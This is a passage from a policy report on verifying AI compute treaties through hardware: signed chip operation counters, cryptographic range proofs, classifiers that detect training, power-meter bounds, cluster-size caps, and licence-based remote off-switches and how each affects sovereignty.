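The most useful figure to send through such a relay is a count of arithmetic operations. Petrie and colleagues suggest that engineers make claims about this count verifiable among the first, because they are simpler than most other claims about how a developer trained a model. Each chip would count its operations over a set period and sign the count. The state that owns the chips would then add up the counts and either release the total or prove a claim about it.

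### What a chip would count

A counter could record operations, memory traffic or the time a chip is busy. Counting operations needs an agreed definition, because a chip's speed depends heavily on how many bits it uses for each number. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speeds of the A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, as 19.5 trillion operations per second on full 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. FLOP strictly means floating-point operations, so a treaty that took the term literally would leave out the integer operations. The American executive order of October 2023 avoided this by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

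A hardware counter records more arithmetic than the model needs. Developers often recompute intermediate results to save memory, which can add about a third to the arithmetic. The counted total will then be higher than an estimate based on the size of the model and its training text, so negotiators would have to specify which figure the limit refers to.

Memory traffic is easier to observe from outside the processor, but it is only loosely related to arithmetic. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n^3 operations and involves 3n^2 numbers, including the result. That is about 670 operations for each number the chip has to move when n is 1,000 and about 6,700 when n is 10,000, so the same amount of traffic can accompany ten times as much arithmetic.

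Busy time is the crudest measure. Multiplying it by the chip's peak speed gives an upper bound on operations, which can prove that a total is under a limit. But a chip that reaches only 40 per cent of its peak would appear to have done 2.5 times its real work, so its owner could use only 40 per cent of the limit and still prove compliance. An owner that needs less than that might accept the overestimate, since the figure doesn't reveal how efficiently its chips run.

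### Protecting the counter

Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging. Whoever controls the host computer can reset, suppress or forge the readings, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026).

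A counter for a treaty would have to count only upwards, keep its value when the power is off and ignore commands from the owner's software. The root of trust would sign the counter's value together with the reporting period. The counter also has to be large, because at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a 64-bit counter overflows in less than 13 hours. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows 96 bits, which would last for millions of years.

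Petrie and Aarne also say that a device which only verifies past use needs a secure enclosure that shows tampering, but the enclosure need not disable the chip in response. A compute report therefore needs no circuit that can stop the chip, which matters to a state that fears remote disablement.

Engineers could put the counter in several places. Reusing the counters already in the H100 would be cheapest, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent. It may also slow programs down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that reading detailed counters through Nvidia's profiling tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to a program's running time, although a purpose-built counter would not need the tool.

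Another design spreads 10,000 small blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. The blocks count down a usage allowance and stop the chip when it runs out, so the design works as an operating licence. A version for reporting alone would have to leave out the part that stops the chip.

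A guarantee processor beside the chip could count operations without any change to the chip's main circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that designing a small processor both sides trust is probably much easier than redesigning whole AI chips to the same standard. Petrie and Aarne think a third party might fit one to existing servers, in a spare slot or in place of the network card. They roughly guess that developers would accept 1 to 2 per cent of extra data-centre cost in normal circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with strong political support. These figures are targets, not estimates of the device's cost. Ansari found no published work on how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

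*Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting an open-source monitoring chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon, under the AI chip's memory stacks. Several leading AI chips use the same memory standard, so one chiplet design could work with all of them. Its position would make it hard to tamper with, and it would not depend on the main processor being trustworthy. But the chiplet monitors memory traffic, which doesn't directly show how many operations the chip has performed. To work that out, the chiplet would have to examine the instructions passing through memory or repeat a random sample of the calculations. It could also read the model's weights, so a hidden fault in it could expose much more than a fault in an operation counter.

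| Where the counting happens | Area, cost and speed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing counters in the chip | No extra area; very slow if read through Nvidia's profiler | In chips on sale, but unprotected |
| Blocks spread across the chip | Under 1 per cent of an H100's transistors | 1.5 to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Guarantee processor beside the chip | Target of 1 to 2 per cent of data-centre cost; slowdown unknown | 3.7 to 7.9 years if built in; sooner as an add-on |
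| Chiplet under the memory | No area on the main processor; speed depends on how much work it repeats | Proposal |

The times in the table are counted from when manufacturers start serious work. The estimate for built-in guarantee processors is one to four years for new designs, plus another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, in time for the largest data centres of this decade. In April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering among mechanisms that lack working prototypes, and in November Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's counters "do not yet exist".

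### From chip counts to 10^26

Suppose a cluster has 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Together they perform 10^19 operations per second, so they need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^26 operations. By then each chip's counter has risen by 4 × 10^21.

If the owner reports quarterly, the first 90 days of the run add 7.8 × 10^25 operations to one quarter's total, and the other 26 days add 2.2 × 10^25 to the next. The cluster has completed a run of 10^26 operations without any quarterly total exceeding that figure. A limit on training runs therefore needs overlapping reporting periods longer than any likely run. For example, the owner might prove every month that the cluster's total for the previous twelve months was below the limit.

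Adding up a fleet's counts is simple as long as each chip is included only once. The pseudonyms described earlier let the verifier discard a second report from the same chip, even with anonymous signing. But the verifier would still see every chip's count, which would reveal how heavily the owner uses its chips and how evenly it spreads work across them.

### Proving a total without releasing it

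A state could keep both the individual counts and their sum secret and prove only that the sum is within the limit. It would use commitments, which are short codes that fix a number in advance without revealing it. The simplest commitment is a hash of the number combined with a long random number, which stops a rival from hashing every plausible value until one matches. Adding the hashes of the counts doesn't give a commitment to their sum, so sums need a different kind of commitment.

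The cryptographer Torben Pedersen published a suitable commitment scheme in 1991. It uses two public values, g and h, from the same kind of mathematical system as the signatures explained earlier, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. A commitment to a count m is C = g^m × h^r, where r is a random number.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and chips count in units of 10^18, which makes the limit T equal to 100 million units. After 90 days, each of the 25,000 chips has counted about 3,110 units, and the total M is 77.75 million. The proof could work like this:

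1. Each chip calculates a commitment to its own count and signs it together with the reporting period. It gives the commitment and signature to an aggregator, an ordinary computer run by the chips' own state, along with the count and the random number.
2. The aggregator forwards the commitments and signatures to the verifier, but keeps the counts and random numbers.
3. The verifier checks the signatures and multiplies the 25,000 commitments together. Multiplication adds the exponents, so the product is C = g^M × h^R, where R is the sum of the random numbers. The verifier now has a commitment to the total without knowing what the total is.
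4. The verifier divides g^T by C. The result, g^(T−M) × h^(−R), is a commitment to the gap between the limit and the total, which is 22.25 million units here.
5. The aggregator proves that the gap is not negative. It writes the gap as 27 binary digits, makes a commitment to each digit and gives a zero-knowledge proof that each one is 0 or 1. It chooses the random numbers so that, when the verifier raises each digit's commitment to its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on) and multiplies the results, the product is exactly the commitment from step 4.

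The last step, called a range proof, is necessary because exponents in such a system wrap around, like the hours on a clock, at a number with dozens of digits. If the total is over the limit, the gap is negative and wraps around to an enormous positive number. Twenty-seven binary digits can represent numbers only up to about 134 million, so they cannot represent that gap.

The verifier learns how many chips reported and that the total is within the limit, but nothing else about their counts. It can add the counts itself without being able to read them, whereas in the earlier scheme, in which guarantee processors combine many claims into one, it has to trust the device that does the addition. The aggregator can't change a count without invalidating a signature, and if it omits a chip, the verifier will notice that a commitment is missing.

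A malicious chip could use the random numbers to send out hidden data. The owner's state can prevent this by choosing the numbers itself, since knowing them does not help it falsify a count. Its aggregator can recalculate every commitment before forwarding it and block any that do not match the recalculated value.

The calculations take little computing power. A typical commitment takes 32 bytes and a signature 64, so the whole cluster would send about 2.4 megabytes. The cryptocurrency Monero already combines Pedersen commitments with range proofs to hide the amounts people pay. A large quantum computer could produce false proofs, but it could not extract the counts from old commitments. The limit must be fixed, because a verifier that could choose a new one for each proof could halve the possible range each time and find the exact total after 27 proofs.

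No cryptography can correct a false count, so the proof is only as reliable as the counters.

### What a fleet total cannot show

If all the chips at a site together performed fewer than 10^26 operations during the period, nobody can have used that many to train a model there. The same reasoning is almost useless for a whole country, because a million chips as fast as those in the example perform 10^26 operations in less than three days. The quarterly total of 3 × 10^27 from the previous section could be one training run, thirty runs of 10^26 or no training at all.

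Much of the uncertainty comes from inference, which means running a finished model for users. It uses the same chips as training and mostly the same matrix multiplications. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer that declares 80 per cent of its computing as inference and 20 per cent as training, while its entire data centre is training one model. In the 116-day example, the declared training would be 2 × 10^25 operations and the real training 10^26, but the signed total would be the same whether the declaration was true or false.

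To assign operations to a particular model, the counts have to travel with the data. Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could do this if everything entering or leaving a chip passed through them. The owner first turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The chip's guarantee processor then picks a new session number and starts counting operations from zero. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a log of all the sessions that have contributed so far and the number of operations each has performed. The receiving processor adds any sessions missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for the others. When the finished weights leave the cluster, they carry a signed certificate that includes the log. The sum of the log's entries is the compute that could have influenced the weights.

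Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, chip A would add the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 instead of 3,000. With separate entries, it records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B. The log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes chips routinely exchange. The method can miss work whose results a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts to generate training text.

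This kind of count would require more disclosure than a fleet total. The log in the certificate reveals how many chips took part, though a state could hide the entries with cryptographic commitments and prove only their sum. Data from outside the cluster is harder to account for, because it may contain the results of earlier computation. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor inspect samples to confirm that people produced the data, which would mean showing training data to an outsider. Alternatively, the developer would publish a hash of any large new dataset and wait, say, three months before using it. If each run could use at most 10^26 operations, building up to 10^27 in stages would take at least 30 months. This would keep the data private, but it would also delay honest developers.

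Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, which researchers still use as a starting point, would give an auditor much more information. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the hardware stores hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. The developer must later produce full copies of the memory that match the hashes, together with the code and data that explain how each copy led to the next. The auditor could then tell training from inference and see which model the chips were working on, but would also receive the model's weights.

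Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to protect the secrets in these records. The owner could keep the records on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and open them only after an incident, or auditors could wait to read them until the secrets had lost their value. A language model running on the owner's premises could also read the logs and report only its conclusion. Proving what data went into a model is further off. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says the existing methods need more research before anyone can use them.

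According to *The Closing Window* (2026), states that don't trust chip monitoring could give each other full visibility of every workload. As a last resort, they could switch off their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose the economic benefits of inference. A state that rejects extra disclosure might therefore have to choose between reporting a compute total that proves little and shutting down its chips at great economic cost.

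### Detecting training from existing readings

A much smaller addition would be to label each count "training" or "other". In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether software could assign the label from readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide. They took nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, clock speeds and the amount of memory in use. None of the readings contains the weights or training data.

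The method relies on the difference in energy use between training and inference. To train on a piece of text, a chip first runs the model forwards, as in inference, and then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so training needs roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

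Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and video processing. They disguised 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds they improved the disguises and then retrained the classifier on them.

The final classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed 1.1 per cent of training and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari tested it on kinds of disguise they left out of its training data, it was right 95.2 per cent of the time on average. Training spread over several GPUs was the easiest to detect, at 99.6 per cent or better, because the traffic between chips provides more clues. The hardest disguises came from the fifth round, in which the evader knew how the previous classifier worked. On fifth-round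 disguises left out of its training data, the classifier was right between 43 and 87 per cent of the time.

Rahman and Tajdari treat that last case as a disaster, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Under a treaty between rivals it would be normal, because China would not accept secret software monitoring its chips, and both states would have to know how the classifier worked. The range of 43 to 87 per cent is therefore a better guide than the headline figure to how the classifier would perform under a treaty. However, Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had only eight GPUs, and none of the disguises that spread training over several GPUs used knowledge of the classifier. Nobody knows how it would perform on a large cluster whose owner had studied it.

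False alarms would matter too. If all 25,000 chips in the example were serving users, a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent would mislabel about 765 of them at any moment. A verifier would therefore have to look for groups of chips that all kept the label for days.

The results also depend on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that the hardware would have to protect the readings from alteration, sign them and confirm that the chip was running the approved classifier. A compute counter needs much the same protections. If the classifier ran inside a guarantee processor, the processor could release two totals per period, one for training and one for everything else. Sending the raw readings abroad instead would give a rival a second-by-second record of what each chip was doing.

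### Tests without trusted firmware

In February 2026 Monfared and colleagues studied what a verifier could learn if it trusted neither the chip's firmware nor the computer that controls the chip. Their tests give the GPU a task with an unpredictable input and time its response, which comes late if the GPU is busy with other work.

Three of the tests use calculation: searching for a number whose hash meets a condition, performing a long chain of steps that must be done in order, and multiplying a series of large matrices. Monfared and colleagues ran each test on an older T4 GPU, an H100 or both while language models were running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. However, the tests use computing power continuously, which raises electricity use and slows legitimate work.

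The fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills a large part of it with random data that can't be compressed, then asks at unpredictable times for a calculation that uses the whole block. Monfared and colleagues used a 60-gigabyte block on an H100 and measured 550 replies. Replies took more than 350 milliseconds longer if the block had moved to the host computer's memory. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU pushed part of the block out and visibly delayed the replies.

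That delay is long enough to detect over a network connection. The test used almost no extra power and hardly slowed other programs, but it would leave only a quarter of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory for other work. It is therefore better suited to confirming that chips declared idle are still idle than to counting operations on busy ones. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure error rates, so a verifier would not yet know how often honest owners would fail the test.

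### What a power meter can establish

A meter on a data centre's power supply does not depend on the chips' circuits. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used limits how many operations the chips can have performed. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how tight that limit is.

In their scenario, an owner declares how much work a machine did, and a verifier compares that with the meter reading. They calculate β, the largest amount of undeclared work consistent with the reading, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. A β of 0.1 would mean that up to a tenth of the machine's capacity could be going to undeclared work.

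The main difficulty is that energy use per operation varies. On an A100, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The chip's power draw with no declared work running also varied, by about 41 watts after allowing for measurement error.

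To find β, Kimpson and colleagues calculate two upper limits on the undeclared work and take the lower one:

energy limit = (h × spread in the cost of a declared operation + spread in idle energy per operation of capacity) ÷ lowest cost of an undeclared operation

time limit = (1 − h) × relative speed of the undeclared work

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. As h rises, uncertainty about energy grows but less time remains for undeclared work, so β is greatest at an intermediate h. With a minimum energy use of 0.51 picojoules and 8-bit work at twice the 16-bit speed, the energy and time limits meet when h is 0.42, and β is 1.16. β can exceed 1 because undeclared work may use the faster 8-bit format.

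This is a worst case that a real machine may be unable to reach. To test how much of it was achievable, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs that used equal energy, one of which included undeclared work, and reached a β of 0.41. The true value for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. In the 25,000-chip example, where 10^26 declared operations use 40 per cent of capacity, a β of 0.41 would mean about 10^26 undeclared operations, as many as in the declared run. This calculation is only an illustration, because they measured single A100s and don't extend the result to a whole data centre.

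A verifier with more information can do better. If it can repeat the declared work on its own chips and knows the clock speed of the owner's chips, β falls to 0.34, but it has no deployable way to learn that speed yet. Without the clock speed, β remains near 1. If the verifier can also assume that any undeclared work resembles two samples of language-model computation that Kimpson and colleagues measured, β falls to 0.071. Excluding the power levels of a completely cold chip lowers it to 0.059.

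The large improvement from repeating the work requires the owner to give the verifier the program and the numbers it processed, including the model's weights. A state that refused would be left with a β of up to 1.16, and even that holds only if someone has confirmed by other means that the declared work took place. A power meter would therefore be more useful as a check on signed counts than as a replacement for them.

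## Reporting or limiting cluster size

A signed compute total doesn't show whether the chips behind it were training one large model or serving many users. An agreement could instead cover how the chips are connected. A small group of chips can serve a model but would take far too long to train a large one. If an owner's chips are in small groups with only slow links between them, the owner cannot use them as one large cluster with ordinary training methods, whatever software the chips run.

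### Why training needs fast links

To divide up a training run, developers usually give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different portion of the text. Each group works out how the weights should change. This set of changes, the gradient, is about as large as the weights. The groups average their gradients before continuing, so at every step each group has to send and receive a file about the size of the model.

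Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates this traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and trained mostly on groups of 128 Nvidia H100s. The gradient took up about 810 gigabytes and each step lasted 6.2 seconds, so each group had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second each way. That is roughly a thousand times what a fast home internet connection carries.

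Chips exchange data at terabytes a second within a server and more slowly between servers, according to *COMPASS-ABS* (2026), a paper on dividing up work in shared GPU clusters. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei all commonly use eight chips to a server, so American and Chinese negotiators could base their definitions on the same unit.

The size of a cluster limits how much training it can do in a given time. The 25,000-chip cluster in the earlier example completes a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 116 days, while 128 of the same chips would need about 62 years. If a country kept all its chips in separate groups of 128, no group could complete such a run for decades, however many chips the country had.

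### Chips that identify their neighbours

One way to establish cluster size is to have the chips identify one another before they exchange data. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure in which guarantee processors control the encryption on every link:

1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which, giving each device's identity number.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices its chip will send to.
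3. It picks a random key for encrypting everything the chip sends, and makes a separately encrypted copy of that key for each declared recipient.
4. The recipients decrypt their copies and can then read the chip's data. A device outside the declared group receives only scrambled data and cannot join the work.

To produce a signed count, the guarantee processors could also compare hashes of the declaration, refuse to connect if the hashes differ, and sign the number of chips in the connected group. The count has to include chips that are connected only through others, because a chip with four direct neighbours may belong to a grid of thousands. The "adjustable cap" in O'Gara and colleagues, which limits how many other chips each chip may communicate with, has to include these indirectly connected chips too.

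The second step mainly determines how much the procedure reveals. In one version, each guarantee processor requests the keys and permission to connect from an outside authority. The authority learns which devices will work together and when, and it can refuse the request. In the other version, the processor reads the keys from a table stored on the device, and only the signed count has to leave the country. The owner could round the count to the nearest power of two or prove only that it is below a limit.

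A state that distrusts the verifier would prefer the stored table, but the manufacturer normally compiles it. If the manufacturer left out a chip's key, the other chips would not connect to that chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the devices' manufacture should publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would use about 3 per cent of its computing power, or 0.5 per cent for the slower links to the wider network. Some network switches do arithmetic on the data passing through them, and these would need their own guarantee processors to read it. Large cloud companies would also have to replace networking equipment they designed themselves. But the encryption would protect owners against anyone who taps the cables to steal a model's weights.

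A cluster-size count is in one respect easier to falsify than a compute total. An owner has to tamper with many chips to hide a large amount of computing from operation counters, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to join clusters that are reported as separate. A verifier would therefore need strong evidence that the secure enclosures were intact, particularly on devices at the edge of each cluster.

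### Fixed sets

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed in 2024 that manufacturers build the limit into the product. In their "fixed set", chips can communicate quickly with a group chosen in advance and only slowly with anything else. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and records in each one which others belong to it.
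2. When the pod starts up, every chip proves its identity to the others with a signature from its root of trust.
3. Chips that pass open their fast links to one another. All other traffic has to use a slow connection.
4. If a chip detects an extra member or altered firmware, it stops working.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already asked companies for designs that could earn an exemption from the export rules. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate with the outside at no more than 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Limiting one direction is enough to hinder ordinary training across groups, because a group that is slow to send its gradient or slow to receive the average falls behind the others. In the same rule, BIS stopped using an individual chip's link speed to decide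 whether it needed an export licence, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted.

A fixed set of chips needs to reveal very little, because the verifier knows its size from manufacture and afterwards needs only proof that the set is intact. But O'Gara and colleagues list proving this remotely and replacing broken chips as unsolved problems. Chips fail fairly often in large clusters. If every replacement needed the manufacturer's approval, a foreign owner would depend on the manufacturer for repairs for as long as the set was in use.

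A limit on the number of chips also goes out of date as chips get faster. A set of 256 chips like those in the earlier example would take 31 years to perform 10^26 operations, but chips ten times as fast would take three. Such a limit would also affect the two countries differently, because Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 chips and would exceed the BIS limit, while a set of 256 faster American chips would not.

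### Pods with slow outside links

Scher and Thiergart adapted the fixed set for chips already in use. Their pods have 128 chips, and the limit is in the network equipment, where a physical switch sets each pod's outside connection to either 1 megabit a second (125 kilobytes) or 400 gigabits a second (50 gigabytes). Inspectors visit at random and cameras monitor the switches and cables, but nobody outside needs access to the code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart rate this highly feasible and expect development to take less than two years.

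The scheme works because text is tiny compared with gradients. Suppose a pod of 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chip per second, and each token takes 4 bytes. The pod must send 128 × 2,000 × 4 bytes, or about 1 megabyte, per second. Now suppose the owner secretly uses the pod to help train a model with a trillion weights of 2 bytes each. One gradient update is 2 terabytes, which takes about 23 days to send at 1 megabyte per second. If training uses 13 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, it needs about 800,000 updates.

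Scher and Thiergart estimate that serving users with Llama takes about 85 kilobytes a second per pod, roughly 1.5 million times less than training. The difference is smaller when the work is divided up in other ways, but they still find it to be at least 1,000-fold.

Their suggested limit of 125 kilobytes a second would be too low for the pod in the example. Without compression, each Llama token takes 17 bits, so the connection could carry only about 460 tokens per chip per second. Their estimate assumes about 310, based on figures Meta published in 2024. As chips and software improve, the limit would burden honest owners, and negotiators would have to keep revising it.

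The slow setting would hamper honest owners in other ways too. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The model would then load in about 16 seconds, but an owner could send out the 2-terabyte gradient in 40 seconds, so the fast periods would have to be short. Pictures and video are a harder problem. If a compressed picture takes up 1 megabyte, a whole pod on the slow setting could send out only one every eight seconds. Owners might have to confine such work to pods under closer supervision.

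The pods also require more disclosure than a signed count. Inspectors would learn where each data centre is and how many pods it contains, and would see from the switch when the owner was loading something large. They might also need to put each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, to rule out hidden transmitters. China would keep its weights and workloads secret but would have to disclose its sites, which a report sent through a relay would keep secret.

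### The draft treaty's bandwidth limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) uses bandwidth to decide which chips an agreement should monitor. It presents a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", meaning one whose combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second or 1,280 gigabytes).

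Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, and 16 H100s because very few individuals own so many. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

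The table compares the speeds in the different proposals, using the gradient from the worked example.

| Outside connection | Speed | Time to send one 2-terabyte update | Time to send 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-chip pod, slow setting | 125 kilobytes a second | 185 days | 400,000 years |
| Pod in the worked example | 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 50,000 years |
| US fixed-set example, 2023 | 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 50 years |
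| Draft treaty's threshold, 2025 | 3.1 gigabytes a second | 11 minutes | 16 years |
| 128-chip pod, fast setting | 50 gigabytes a second | 40 seconds | 1 year |

The draft treaty's figure is 25,000 times the pods' slow setting, but it serves a different purpose. Scher and Thiergart want a connection so slow that the verifier does not need to inspect the workload. Under the draft treaty, slowing the connection would not free a data centre from monitoring, because all the chips in one building count together anyway. The draft therefore does not offer less inspection in return for a bandwidth cap, and that exchange is the main attraction of a cap for a state that wants to disclose little.

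Even the draft treaty's threshold would make ordinary training across separate groups impractically slow. However, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a determined developer could carry out large training runs across many small, weakly linked sites, at extra cost and with efficiency losses that grow with scale. A cap would therefore make a violation slower and more expensive but could not by itself prove that none was taking place. The verifier would also need to know roughly how many chips the other state had. Rahman recommends tracking chips, auditing accounts and protecting whistleblowers, all of which require more disclosure than a count of connected chips. A signed compute total would help in a less intrusive way, because an inefficient run needs more operations and so uses more of any national limit.

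Changes in how developers use computing could weaken caps further. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers may come to spend most of their computing on generating training data with existing models. That work is inference, which a small pod with a slow connection can do.

### Whether a cap limits sovereignty

If chips only report their cluster size, the owner can still exceed a limit and face the consequences, but a cap built into the hardware removes that choice. Losing it is a different harm from remote disablement, since nobody abroad can stop a fixed set of chips by sending it a command. But the country that makes the set decides what the buyer can build with it, and the restriction remains even if the treaty ends or the other side breaks it. The 2024 opinion piece *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* objects that such controls let chip designers, manufacturers or the US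 government determine how others use advanced chips.

Cluster size is already a sensitive subject in China because of export licensing. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses American controls that become stricter as the buyer's cluster grows and would probably require prior US government approval above 1,000 chips. It argues that the easier terms for small purchases draw scattered demand into "a comprehensive U.S. regulatory network". A fixed set of chips sold under an export exemption would invite the same complaint. China might accept a limit on cluster size in chips it made itself if American chips had the same limit, but the United States would then need a way to check the Chinese hardware.

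An adjustable cap would be less permanent. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chips periodically check the cap and reduce or stop their communication if an authorised body has lowered it. However, if that body were foreign, it could break up a cluster from abroad, which would revive the fear of remote disablement.

The pods with switches interfere least with sovereignty, because the owner's own staff can restore the fast links in an afternoon. Scher and Thiergart count this as an advantage, because a government could easily leave the treaty, and as a weakness, because it could easily break it. How much the weakness matters depends on the treaty's limit on training compute. If a state reconnected 25,000 chips, it would need 116 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a verifier that noticed within a week would have more than three months to respond. The same chips would pass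 the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in only about 28 hours.

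## Designs with no remote off switch

A pod with switches does not let any foreign state stop its chips, but some other designs give outsiders that power. China's internet regulator listed "remote shutdown" among its concerns about the H20, so a Chinese owner would want to know whether a treaty chip would keep working after a dispute with the United States.

### Who can stop a chip

Under a reporting-only arrangement, the chip keeps working even if the owner never sends its signed count to the verifier. Petrie and colleagues conclude that such a design gives states no coercive power they did not already have. That is true only if the counter that produces the count cannot block the chip. Some proposed guarantee processors sit on the path that all the chip's data must take, so they could stop the chip by withholding data, whatever the treaty allowed. A state that wants only reporting should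 prefer a counter that can observe the chip but not interrupt it.

A fixed limit also works without outside messages. The maker might build a cap of 10^26 operations per training run into permanent circuitry. Guarantee processors would pass along their logs of operations with the data, as in the counting method described earlier, and block any step that took the total over the cap. As with a fixed set of chips, this is not remote disablement, because nobody could lower the cap later. The permanent circuitry would also prevent anyone from correcting mistakes or closing loopholes during the life of the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI development, warns, for example, that owners might evade caps on individual chips by splitting a large run into many small ones.

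Other designs let the rules change after manufacture, but only if several states sign the change. Each chip holds those states' public keys. When new firmware arrives, the guarantee processor hashes it, checks the signatures, counts each state once and installs it if enough states have signed. If the installed rules never expire, other states can block a change but cannot impose one or stop the chip. If the rules expire after three months, a state may be able to stop the chip by refusing to sign a replacement.

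An operating licence, which a chip needs in order to keep running, gives an outside party the most direct control. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the steps for the design that spreads thousands of small blocks across a chip:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, and the circuit it controls does not work.
2. Each block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to the licensing authority.
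3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its circuit and the chip no longer works properly.

The authority stops a chip by withholding new licences, not by sending an "off" command. Petrie explains that such a command would be unreliable, because an owner could shield the chip and keep it off the internet. Disconnecting the chip gives its owner no protection against withheld licences. Since the allowance returns to zero at every restart, even a power cut would leave a data centre idle until new licences arrived.

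Honest owners could also lose the use of their chips without the licensing authority intending it. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop for good, and if the network went down, they would stop when their licences ran out. Petrie recommends backup keys in several places, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on storage devices, but these measures don't help if the authority chooses not to sign new licences.

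If n states share the authority to license a chip and a licence needs k signatures, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chip. If the United States and China are the only signatories, requiring both signatures lets either stop the other's chips, while requiring only one prevents this because each can license its own. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

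| Arrangement | What can stop a working chip | Remote disablement? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Nothing outside it | No |
| Limit fixed at manufacture | The limit itself | No, but the owner cannot remove the limit |
| Shared rules that never expire | Nothing outside it, because the owner can decline new rules | No |
| Shared rules that expire | Too few signatures for a renewal | Yes, unless the owner's state can renew them alone |
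| Licence from one foreign party | That party's refusal | Yes |
| Licence from any one of several states, including the owner's | Refusal by all of them | Not by a foreign state alone |

A location lock, which restricts any chip that fails a delay check, should be grouped with the licences, because whoever runs the landmark servers can stop a chip by not answering it. Petrie and colleagues propose reducing this risk by making the chip's messages anonymous and accepting landmarks run by several states, but they concede that an operator might ignore every chip that did not identify itself.

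### Checking that no off command exists

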